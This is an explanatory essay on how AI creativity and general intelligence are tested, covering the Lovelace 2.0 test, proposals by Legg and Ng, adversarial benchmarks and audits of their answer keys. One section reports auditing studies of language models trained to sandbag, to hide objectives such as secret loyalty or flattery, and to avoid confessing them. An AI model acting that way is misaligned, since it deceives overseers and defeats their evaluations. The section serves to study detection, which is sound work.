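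Comparing two systems is fairer if the same evaluators give both the same requests. Riedl suggested to Slate that researchers could record a judge's requests and try them on many AIs. This removes differences between judges, but if the judge wrote the requests while watching one system, the later ones may target that system's weaknesses. The recording also ends where that system failed, which leaves no further requests to give a better one. Writing all the requests beforehand would avoid both problems, but the evaluators could then no longer respond to what they see.

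Even with equally difficult constraints, luck has a large effect because one failure ends the run. Suppose that a system meets any given constraint with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and makes a fresh artefact for each test. It passes a test with k constraints with probability 0.95^k. To get through the first m tests it has to meet 1 + 2 + … + m constraints in total, so the probability of doing so is

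0.95^(m(m + 1)/2)

The chance of passing the first two tests is 0.95³, or 86%, and the chance of passing the first eight is 0.95³⁶, or 16%. About one evaluator in seven would record no more than one pass and about one in six would record eight or more, even though all of them would be testing the same system with equally hard requests. The average is 4.6 passes, with a standard deviation of 2.9. With 30 evaluators, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about one test on either side of the mean, and those evaluators would have to judge roughly 170 artefacts. Riedl says only that a sufficiently large number of evaluators should give a good idea of a system's capabilities. *Creativity and Machine Learning* praises the test for being quantitative and applicable to any field, but lists the amount of human work as its main limitation.

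Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by asking for several artefacts at each number of constraints and reporting the share that passed. This would take even more work, but one failure on an easy request would no longer decide an evaluator's whole score.

### What it takes to satisfy an evaluator

Suppose Anna's fourth request is for a story that is set in a lighthouse, is narrated by the keeper's dog, ends with a power cut and never mentions the sea. The system writes one in which the dog barks at a seabird. Anna fails the story, but another evaluator might pass it. Riedl's third condition requires only that the evaluator be satisfied, and he gives no rubric for such cases.

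Riedl tried to make the verdict less subjective. According to a Georgia Tech press release, evaluators can work with defined constraints and don't have to judge whether an artefact surprised them. But a constraint can be anything expressible in natural language, so an evaluator may ask for a funny story or a sad drawing, and then has to make the kind of judgement Riedl wanted to avoid. The first part of the condition has the same difficulty, since people can disagree about whether a list of events is a story. A study could have two people judge each artefact independently and report how often they agree. It could also allow only constraints that anyone can check, but that would exclude many of the requests that make the test interesting.

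The system also can't revise an artefact that fails. Riedl's evaluator doesn't point out the seabird and ask for a corrected story. To repeat the test, the evaluator makes a new and harder demand. A system that would have corrected the story as soon as it was criticised therefore gets the same score as one that could never have written it.

### A test for sceptics, without a pass mark

Riedl designed the test to encourage scepticism. Evaluators, whether or not they know anything about AI, can choose constraints they expect the system to fail to meet. An evaluator who set out to disprove the system's intelligence should be surprised if it succeeds. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that when the system passes, the judge can't tell whether the challenge was too easy, and so makes the next one harder.

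A sceptic's failed attempt to defeat a system is better evidence of the system's ability than an admirer's approval of an easy poem. Defeating the system means much less, because a run normally continues until the system fails. The useful information is how far the system got before failing, which depends on how hard the evaluator made each step.

Riedl concedes that these features leave the test without a threshold above which a machine counts as intelligent. But he told MIT Technology Review that any such boundary is ultimately futile and that nobody would think of setting one for people. He also agreed with Slate's interviewer that the test is more of a tool for comparing AIs.

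Scores are still comparable only if every evaluator stops for the same reason, and Riedl's accounts differ on when to stop. In the paper, the evaluator stops at the first failure. He told Slate that a judge may also stop once satisfied that the system has shown enough intelligence. An evaluator who stops after three passes should report the score as "at least 3", which can't simply be averaged with the others. This is probably more common now than in 2014, when Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass. Current language models can easily write his alien story, so an evaluator may run out of patience before the system fails.

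Human controls would make the scores easier to interpret. If ordinary people given the same requests averaged six passes, a machine that scored four could be judged below the human average, even without a pass mark. Riedl's procedure doesn't include human controls, although he wants machines to reach an amateur's level.

### Creativity tests without requests

Riedl's test differs from most earlier tests of machine creativity in letting the examiner make requests. In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* (2011), Pease and Colton reviewed several tests based on Turing's and found that all had dropped interaction, which they considered the Turing test's main strength. In one, people listened to music and said which pieces a machine had composed. In another, proposed by the philosopher Margaret Boden, a program passes if people can't distinguish its art from a person's, or if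 they see as much aesthetic value in it. Boden judged that *Starfish* had passed. This was a computer-generated starfish that seemed to live inside a glass table and reacted to visitors. Pease and Colton objected that people had conceived, designed and programmed it, and that the software did nothing imaginative.

Pease and Colton suggested that an interrogator might ask a program to draw something warm, to change the rules of Impressionism and draw something in the new style, or to explain why its best painting is good. They thought no program of the time came close to passing such a test, and wanted measures that could detect smaller advances. Riedl's score does detect them, and his evaluator can make the first two requests. But the evaluator only judges artefacts and never questions the machine about them, so his test still lacks an important part of what Pease and Colton wanted.

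Pease and Colton's second objection applies to any test based on imitation. People can often tell a child's drawing from an adult's without concluding that the child is less creative, and Pease and Colton see no reason to treat machines differently. Riedl's test avoids this objection because the evaluator knows that the artist is a machine and doesn't ask it to pass for a person.

*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) uses the Lovelace name but tests whether people can tell AI images from human-made ones. The participants were 46 Polish master's students of cognitive or computer science. The AI images came almost entirely from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that newer systems have since replaced. The students were right 75.2% of the time when picking the AI image from each of five pairs, but 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing, when judging whether AI had made each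 of three single images. In a separate set of four images, they liked the two by AI about as much as the two by people.

Gajewska writes that this corresponds closely to Riedl's idea, but the students did not choose the type of artefact or set any constraints, and there was no referee. She used pictures that OpenAI had posted online because she wanted good ones without errors. The study therefore shows how students judged pictures that OpenAI had selected, not what DALL-E 2 would have produced on request.

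The choice of images also limits what can be concluded from the percentages. One pair set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside DALL-E 2's reworking of it, and 93.5% of the students answered correctly, but they may have recognised the original, one of the most famous paintings in the world. Without that pair, accuracy on the pairs falls to about 71%. Accuracy on single images was low largely because only 21.7% identified one picture, a melancholy puppy in a diner in the style of Edward Hopper, as AI-made. Gajewska plausibly suggests that the pairs were easier because students could compare two pictures, but the two tasks used different pictures, which could also explain the gap.

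Gajewska proposes a follow-up much closer to Riedl's test. A judge would write the constraints, DALL-E and a person would each try to make a picture that meets them, and the judge would decide which one succeeded. The test would run for several rounds, with different judges. It would also include the human control that Riedl left out.

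## Tests of general intelligence in which the examiner may change the domain

Riedl's evaluator picks one kind of artefact and keeps adding requirements to it, so a system that wrote excellent stories but couldn't read a bus timetable could score well. Other proposals let the examiner switch from stories to timetables at will. They aim to detect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Developers can't easily prepare a system for such a test, but it is also hard to say when the system has passed.

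### Five proposals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *General intelligence test* that a general intelligence is one that doesn't behave stupidly in an unfamiliar environment. The tester picks the environment and keeps it secret. Armstrong would even let testers change the rules or cheat, because he thinks a test is more informative when the tester has fewer restrictions. He worried that a program built for the Turing test might use the millions of examples online to learn to hold any conversation, so he wanted testers to be able to test something other than conversation. He gave no rule for when to stop testing, and he admitted that the definition wasn't yet precise. One reader proposed that "stupidly" should mean failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals.

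Hernández-Orallo keeps the contest between tester and system but removes the person whom Turing's machine had to imitate. In what he calls adversarial testing, a program chooses each question based on the previous answers and also judges the replies. It looks for questions at the edge of what the system can do. He gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which named Queen Elizabeth I when asked who was president of the United States in 1600. Questions about real presidents would not have exposed that weakness. The test places the system on a scale of difficulty, so one wrong answer does not mean the system fails. A version he designed with David Dowe in 2010 can stop at any time, and its estimate improves the longer it runs. But someone must first build a meaningful scale for every ability the test covers, and he concedes that this work has barely begun.

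*How to benchmark AGI*, a paper for a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes an "Adversarial Game" and defines an AGI as a system that can consistently win it against human players. The paper also presents earlier definitions of AGI as special cases of the game.

In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg described a two-stage test for "minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The first stage is a large suite of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which typical human performance is already known. A system must match that performance on every task to pass. In the second stage, a team of people gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team picks the domains and may look inside the system.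 The system fails if they find one such task. If they have found none after a few months, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for most practical purposes. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg granted that such a task might still exist even after people had tried and failed to find one.

Legg doesn't say who would settle a dispute about whether people can typically do a task. The first stage uses measurements of human performance to decide this. In the second, the team looks for something "that we believe people can typically do", so it relies on its own belief unless someone also tests people on the task.

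In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, from January 2026, the judge designs a work experience lasting several days and reveals nothing about it beforehand. The test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, uses a machine with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, which is a higher standard than Legg's typical person. Each test covers one job, and Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must do. If a computer learned call-centre work, the judge would need a second test to find out whether it could also learn bookkeeping.

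### Why people would fail too

If a tester can move on after every success and needs only one failure to win, almost anyone will fail eventually. If a competent person gets one ordinary task in 50 wrong, her chance of completing 100 independent tasks without an error is 0.98^100, or 13%. For 300 tasks, it is about 0.2%.

Readers of Armstrong's post objected on these grounds. One pointed out that people fail at mundane tasks such as finding a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong accepted that humans are stupid in many domains and concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree. He also admitted that his criteria were unfair to the AI, and that he couldn't think of a test that would fail systems without general intelligence but pass those with it.

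Legg's wording doesn't avoid the problem. He counts only tasks that people can typically do, but a person who can do most of these may still be unable to do all of them. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) are an example. In each one, as Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* explains, the solver works out a hidden rule from small coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports on a study of the second version with more than 400 people. About three-quarters of those who attempted a given puzzle solved it, so each puzzle is arguably something people can typically do. But the average person scored 60%. At that rate, someone given five equally hard, independent puzzles would have an 8% chance of solving them all.

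One reader of Armstrong's post compared the humans in a Turing test to the control rats in a drug trial, because they prevent anyone from setting silly standards for the machines. The choice of control can change the result. Panels of experts solved every puzzle in the ARC study, so a system that solved 80% would beat the average individual and lose to the panel. In a search like Legg's, the team spends months looking for tasks that the machine fails, so it should also spend time looking for tasks that the human control fails.

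A referee can veto unfair requests, as in the Lovelace 2.0 test. *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* gives "What number am I thinking of?" as an example of such a request. A harder case is a request to factorise a huge number that the tester made by multiplying two primes. It looks like ordinary mathematics, but the tester knows the answer only because they chose the primes. A referee who asks whether an ordinary person could do the task would reject both requests. That rule doesn't work for testing abilities beyond the human level, because people can't do any of those tasks.

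The designer can also set limits beforehand, including how many failures the system may make. On a test of 100 tasks that allows five failures, a person who gets one task in 50 wrong has a 98% chance of passing, while a system that gets one in ten wrong has a 6% chance. If no failures were allowed, that person would fail the test seven times out of eight.

Armstrong objects to limits because they help developers prepare. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) demonstrates this on a small scale with its own twelve tests. A learning program passed all twelve after its settings had been adjusted in response to its failures, although no part of it referred to a test and the paper says it wasn't intelligent in any meaningful sense. The paper rejects secrecy as a remedy because its tests are meant to be open and reproducible.

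A designer can publish the number of tasks, the time allowed and the number of permitted failures, but keep the domains and tasks hidden until the day of the test. Developers would still learn the format, and could neglect anything that doesn't fit it. Once the tasks are public, the next test needs new ones, so each test takes about as much work to prepare as the last.

### What "no failure found" supports

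Suppose a system completes n tasks and the testers find no failure. If the tasks are a random sample and the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or

3/n

With no failures in 300 tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

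This assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a share s, each task produces a noticed failure with probability p × s. The bound of 3/n then applies to that product, and the bound on p itself becomes

3/(ns)

| Tasks with no failure noticed | Testers notice all failures | Testers notice half | Testers notice a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
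| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Neither bound applies to tasks that a tester has chosen. A random sample needs a defined collection to draw from, such as all the calls that a call centre received last year. Nobody has a list of everything people can do with their minds, and Legg told Patel that nobody ever will, so testers choose what occurs to them. If ordinary tasks fall into ten equally common domains and a system fails everything in one of them, such as reading diagrams, a team that never thinks of diagrams can run 300 tasks without a failure. The formula then gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 10%.

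A tester who chooses the tasks can make a test much more severe than a random sample would. If the tester suspects that the system can't read diagrams, the first question may expose the weakness, even if diagrams turn up in only one ordinary task in 10,000. Related tasks aren't independent evidence, so a tester may learn little more from 50 versions of one logic puzzle than from the first.

An unsuccessful search therefore can't give a failure rate. It can make a serious flaw less likely, by an amount that depends on how often such searches find flaws that are there. Suppose the odds are even beforehand that the system has a particular kind of flaw, and that the search never reports a flaw that doesn't exist. If it would find a real one with probability f, the probability that the flaw is there after the search has found nothing is

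(1 − f)/(2 − f)

If a search finds no such flaw, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 5% when the search detects 95% of them, but only to about 38% when it detects 40%.

### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers can measure f by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to people who don't know what the flaw is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of this kind on a model trained to have a hidden objective. That audit inspired a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where Taylor, Black and colleagues used models that deliberately do worse on some tests than they could. This game is closer to Legg's problem because the searchers are trying to find out what a model can do.

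One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which were underperforming and on which tests. The second team had the models' test results, access to their internal workings, and a weaker model that they knew to be sound. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, in which they could also retrain the models. A referee enforced the rules and judged their report. The second team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, and their errors included both misses and false alarms.

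Two of the five models were underperforming, so a team that accused all five without examining them would also have got two right. The game therefore included sound models to test for false alarms, which Marks and colleagues' audit had not done. Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate a detection rate from a single team and five models. The team also had little time by Legg's standards. Four people working full-time for two months would have more than five times as much.

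Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI instead of human searchers to measure how often an investigator finds a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the examined model to continue.

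These rates are partly inflated because the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, was allowed ten guesses, and was not penalised for wrong ones. But the models had been made hard to expose, and skilled people or a stronger AI might do better.

The investigator's success also varied widely between flaws. Using chat alone, it found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of another AI testing tool's conversations with the model, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, while its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Two searches with similar average success rates can miss different flaws, which is a good reason to have several teams use different methods rather than give one team more time.

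False alarms can be just as common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read answers from models and described any hidden quirk it found. When a model had no planted quirk, the auditor correctly said so in only about half of its attempts. When the model was instructed not to deny having a goal, the share fell to 8%. The auditor usually reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which one could attribute to almost any chatbot.

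A false alarm would do less damage in Legg's test. If the team claims that people can read a certain diagram and the system can't, anyone can give the diagram to both and check. Misses are harder to correct. The audit figures are only a rough guide to how often they would happen, because a model with a secret loyalty has learnt to hide it, whereas a model that can't read diagrams will usually fail as soon as somebody shows it one. Researchers could test how good a team is at Legg's task by removing some ordinary ability from a model and seeing whether the team notices.

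### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, after OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed.

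The strongest evidence it describes comes from ARC-AGI-3, a version of ARC in which the system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured Astra's score at 62.7% with its standard software for connecting models to the test, and at 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This is a demanding test of adaptation, with a human comparison group. But the foundation chose the kind of environment in advance, and it cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

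The other results are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Under Legg's rule, the AutomationBench score counts against Astra only if typical people do better, and the FrontierMath score is far beyond what he requires. For the Turing test and the 2001 Lovelace Test, AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also mentions a proposed proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, but a different OpenAI model produced that proof.

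Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, responded to Huang by citing a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The test consists of ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. But the tasks are public, so developers can prepare for them, and the examiner cannot switch to a task outside the list.

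None of the evidence the society describes comes from a search like the one Legg proposed. The society's comparison is dated 10 September, a week after the release began, so an outside team that started at the release would have had seven days instead of a month or two. OpenAI could have organised a search earlier, but outsiders could judge it only if the company published who searched, for how long, with what access and what they found. An independent team would also need OpenAI's permission to look inside the model.

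## Writing questions until a model fails

The team in Legg's test needs to find only one task that a system fails. Other researchers have paid people to find thousands of questions that a model gets wrong, and then used those questions as a benchmark. Each tester writes a question, sees the model's answer, and tries again if the model gets it right.

### Adversarial NLI

In an early large example, *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers write statements to test models on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Each worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to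 each label. Workers continued until the model erred or they reached the limit, which was five tries in the first round and ten in the next two.

One passage reported that a motorcyclist had hit a lamppost. The writer stated that the lamppost was stationary, which is definitely correct, but the model labelled it "neither".

A model can appear to have been fooled when the writer has actually mislabelled the statement. Two other people therefore labelled every statement on which the model disagreed with the writer, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus only for errors that these checkers confirmed. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the examples collected so far, and the next writers had to fool that model.

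| Round | Limit on tries | Median tries per confirmed error | Median time per confirmed error | Claimed errors, share of all examples | Confirmed errors, share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 125 seconds | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 189 seconds | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 157 seconds | 17.5% | 8.6% |

Over all three rounds, writers claimed an error on 18.5% of examples and checkers confirmed one on 9.5%. About half of the claimed errors were therefore not confirmed, though some of these may have been real errors on which the checkers couldn't agree. Nie and colleagues treat the rising number of tries as a sign that the models had improved. The higher limit in later rounds may account for part of the rise, since a success in the first round could take at most five tries.

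The checking seems to have worked well. An expert who examined 500 confirmed examples from each round considered only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. Agreement between the writers and the first two checkers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), was between 0.68 and 0.72. But Nie and colleagues calculated this kappa only on examples that had passed the check, so it leaves out the worst disagreements.

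Checkers can also share a writer's questionable judgement. In one passage, Greg answers a survey with all the information he feels comfortable giving. The writer labelled "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing" definitely incorrect, and both checkers agreed. The model's label was definitely correct, which is right in formal logic because anyone who gives all of something gives some of it. People usually take "some" to mean "not all", so the writer's label is defensible, but the example is weak evidence that the model can't reason.

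*Dynabench* (2021) applied the method through an open website where people write examples meant to fool current models over repeated rounds, so the benchmark keeps changing.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts wrote the questions for a more recent project, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. One question is how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. The University of Sydney (2026) announced the study's publication in Nature in January 2026.

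Before a contributor could submit a question, four AI models tried to answer it, or six if it had no image. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, perhaps by guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the exam.

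The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. They looked for original, difficult questions with a single objectively correct answer that a web search wouldn't turn up. In the second round, the organisers and the most thorough of the first reviewers chose the best questions. But reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and few people can check a graduate-level derivation that quickly. The answer key therefore depended largely on trusting the people who wrote the questions. Nie and colleagues' checkers had answered every question themselves, but their questions were about everyday things and much easier to check.

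### Why selecting failures selects mistakes

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail. A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails will keep nearly every question with a wrong key, while discarding most of the questions the model can answer.

Suppose that a model errs on 5% of 1,000 sound questions, which makes 50 real errors. The writers have given 3% of the questions, or 30, a wrong answer key, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model answers 95% of those 30 correctly, so on average 28.5 right answers look like failures. Ignoring the rare case where the model and the key give the same wrong answer, the share of apparent failures that are spurious is

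28.5 / (50 + 28.5) = 0.36

Writers who are wrong only 3% of the time have produced a collection of failures in which more than a third are not failures at all. If the model errs at rate e and the keys are wrong at rate w, the share is

w(1 − e) / (e + w(1 − e))

With the same writers, the share of claimed failures that are false is 3% for a model that errs on half the questions and 75% for one that errs on 1%. Unchecked claims of failure are therefore less reliable when the model is better. The figures from Adversarial NLI fit this pattern. Checkers failed to confirm 38% of the claimed errors in the first round and about half in the later rounds, when the models were stronger.

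Testing each question on several models increases the share of accepted questions that have wrong answer keys. A question with a correct key is accepted only if every model gets it wrong, while one with a wrong key is almost always accepted because correct answers are marked wrong. Extra tries also give writers more chances to make a mistake. By the formula for repeated attempts, a writer who gets the key wrong 3% of the time has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries.

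The same arithmetic applies roughly to Humanity's Last Exam, where about 19% of attempts defeated the models. If 3% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and almost all of those got through, they would have made up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

An independent check takes little work compared with the damage it prevents, because only the apparent failures need one. In the invented example, a checker would have to solve 78 or 79 questions instead of 1,000. If the checker caught 80% of the spurious failures and rejected no real ones, the spurious share would fall from 36% to 10%.

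### Audits of the answer keys

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its own tools together with independent experts. They found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

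The organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied in a revised version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and let the question writers respond to objections. They put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as disputed if a single reviewer dissented. For the whole public exam, they estimated a rate of 15.4% from a sample of 200 questions, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

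They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that supports the official answer. This is a good reason to use several reviewers. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. Such an answer may well be right, but if nobody else can check it, a model's disagreement with it is poor evidence that the model failed. Giving authors a right of reply also has a drawback, because the person who may know the subject best has a stake in keeping the question.

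Even by the organisers' estimate of how often experts dispute the official answers, a system that always answered correctly would score about 85% if all the disputed answers were wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. There were fewer wrong answers than revisions because some revisions corrected only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

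One question with a wrong official answer was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts a proposal when the same model does both. The official answer was below 1, on the grounds that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the theory implies. A model that applied the theory correctly would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question qualify for the exam.

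The audit also retested models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

These scores date from February 2026, and newer models have since appeared. The scores are far above those in the original paper, where GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Correcting the wrong answer keys added 8 to 12 percentage points to every score but left the order of the models unchanged, apart from breaking a tie.

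The size of the gain is less certain. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They used answers from AI models as supporting evidence when deciding which answer keys to correct. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrections may lean towards answers that models tend to give. Experts who hadn't seen the models' answers could test this by solving a sample of the revised questions.

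### Questions written against one model

Even if every answer key is right, the questions may be unfair to the model the writers were trying to defeat. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. On a test of only the questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. If they always failed the same questions, both would score 0%. Real models share some of their errors, so the second model's score would fall somewhere in between.

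In the last round of Adversarial NLI, for example, writers composed questions to fool versions of RoBERTa, a language model that scored about 91% on a standard NLI test. BERT, an older model, scored 86% on that test after similar training. On the questions written against RoBERTa, BERT scored 33.4% and RoBERTa 20.4%. Guessing gives 33%, so BERT showed no ability on these questions. It scored higher than the better model only because the questions had been selected for RoBERTa's errors rather than its own.

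Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using a program instead of human writers. The program trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question, discards the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats this on the rest. The researchers applied it to four existing benchmarks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and then tested all 18 on the remaining questions.

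Almost every model fell in the ranking when it was the one used to filter the questions, usually by several places, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the filter. One reason is that strong filters left the models' scores close together. On one NLI benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter, so a few questions could change the order.

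People also agreed less on the questions that survived stronger filters, at least in the two benchmarks for which Phang and colleagues had five people's labels for each question. They couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but lower agreement is what one would expect if selecting for model failure also selects for human mistakes.

The experiment is less informative about questions that people write. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in Adversarial NLI and another human-written set, but only two of their 18 models were ones the writers had tried to fool. GPT-4o helped to filter the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which partly explains its low score of 2.7%. Yet Grok 2, which wasn't one of the filters, scored only 3.0%. Each question had to defeat several different models, which may have spread the disadvantage more evenly.

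Phang and colleagues discuss using a mixture of models in this way as one remedy, but note that it costs more and doesn't remove the disputed questions. Nie and colleagues had varied the opposing model in the later rounds, but only among copies of RoBERTa, which probably shared most of their weaknesses. For disputed questions, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels and scoring a model on how well it predicts the spread of opinion. They also advise against using the filter model to measure how hard the resulting test is. A designer can go further by leaving that model out of the ranking or by including questions it answered correctly.

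To compare models fairly, researchers could instead randomly assign writers to models, give them the same limit on tries, and count the confirmed errors per try. Each model would then face people looking for its own weaknesses. Nie and colleagues already proposed measuring a model's quality by the tries and time needed per confirmed error. But this method requires new writers and checkers for each new model, whereas researchers can rerun Humanity's Last Exam automatically.

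## Criticism and revision: what a second attempt measures

In Adversarial NLI, writers kept rewriting a statement until the model got it wrong. Many testers instead keep the task the same, criticise the answer and let the system try again until it gets the task right. A system that succeeds on the second attempt may have understood its mistake, but it may also have dropped its first answer merely because somebody objected, or copied a solution the tester supplied.

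### How much a criticism gives away

Someone who guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right. If the tester says only "wrong, try again" and the guesser never repeats an option, the chance of finding the answer rises to 50% with one further try, 75% with two and 100% with three. With n options and r further tries, the chance is (r + 1)/n, up to a maximum of 1. On a yes/no question, "wrong" reveals the answer. On a task that calls for a proof or a number, it rules out only one of a huge number of possible answers, so a later success is much better evidence of ability.

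Criticisms also differ in how much of the solution they contain. In one problem from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, and two melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer for how long he needs to have 60 is five hours. Suppose a model subtracts two snowballs an hour instead of eight and answers three hours and 20 minutes.

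| Criticism | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| "That's wrong." | Find the mistake, correct it and redo the sum |
| "You have the melting rate wrong." | Work out the right rate and redo the sum |
| "Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12." | Divide 60 by 12 |

A model that succeeds after the first criticism has shown that it can find its own mistake. If it succeeds only after the second, it has shown that it can repair a fault somebody points out, and if it succeeds only after the third, it has shown little more than that it can follow an instruction. Failing after the third criticism is a much worse result than failing after the first.

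Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured what each level of criticism adds to a revision. They had a model make four faulty versions of each of 500 answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital detail. Two models then revised the faulty answers with different amounts of help.

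| Help given | Faults repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Faults repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to improve the answer, with no criticism | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The first row is the control, a plain second try. Gemini repaired 86.3% of the faults without any criticism, so a tester who reported only the 95.6% would make the criticism look far more important than it was. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, depended on the critic for a large part of its success. Elsewhere in the paper, the first and last figures for Qwen3-8B are 42.7% and 77.9%, a slightly larger gain. The two middle grades are based on only 400 faulty answers, and Gemini had planted the faults. A model may find it harder to spot a mistake it made while trying to get the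 answer right than a planted one.

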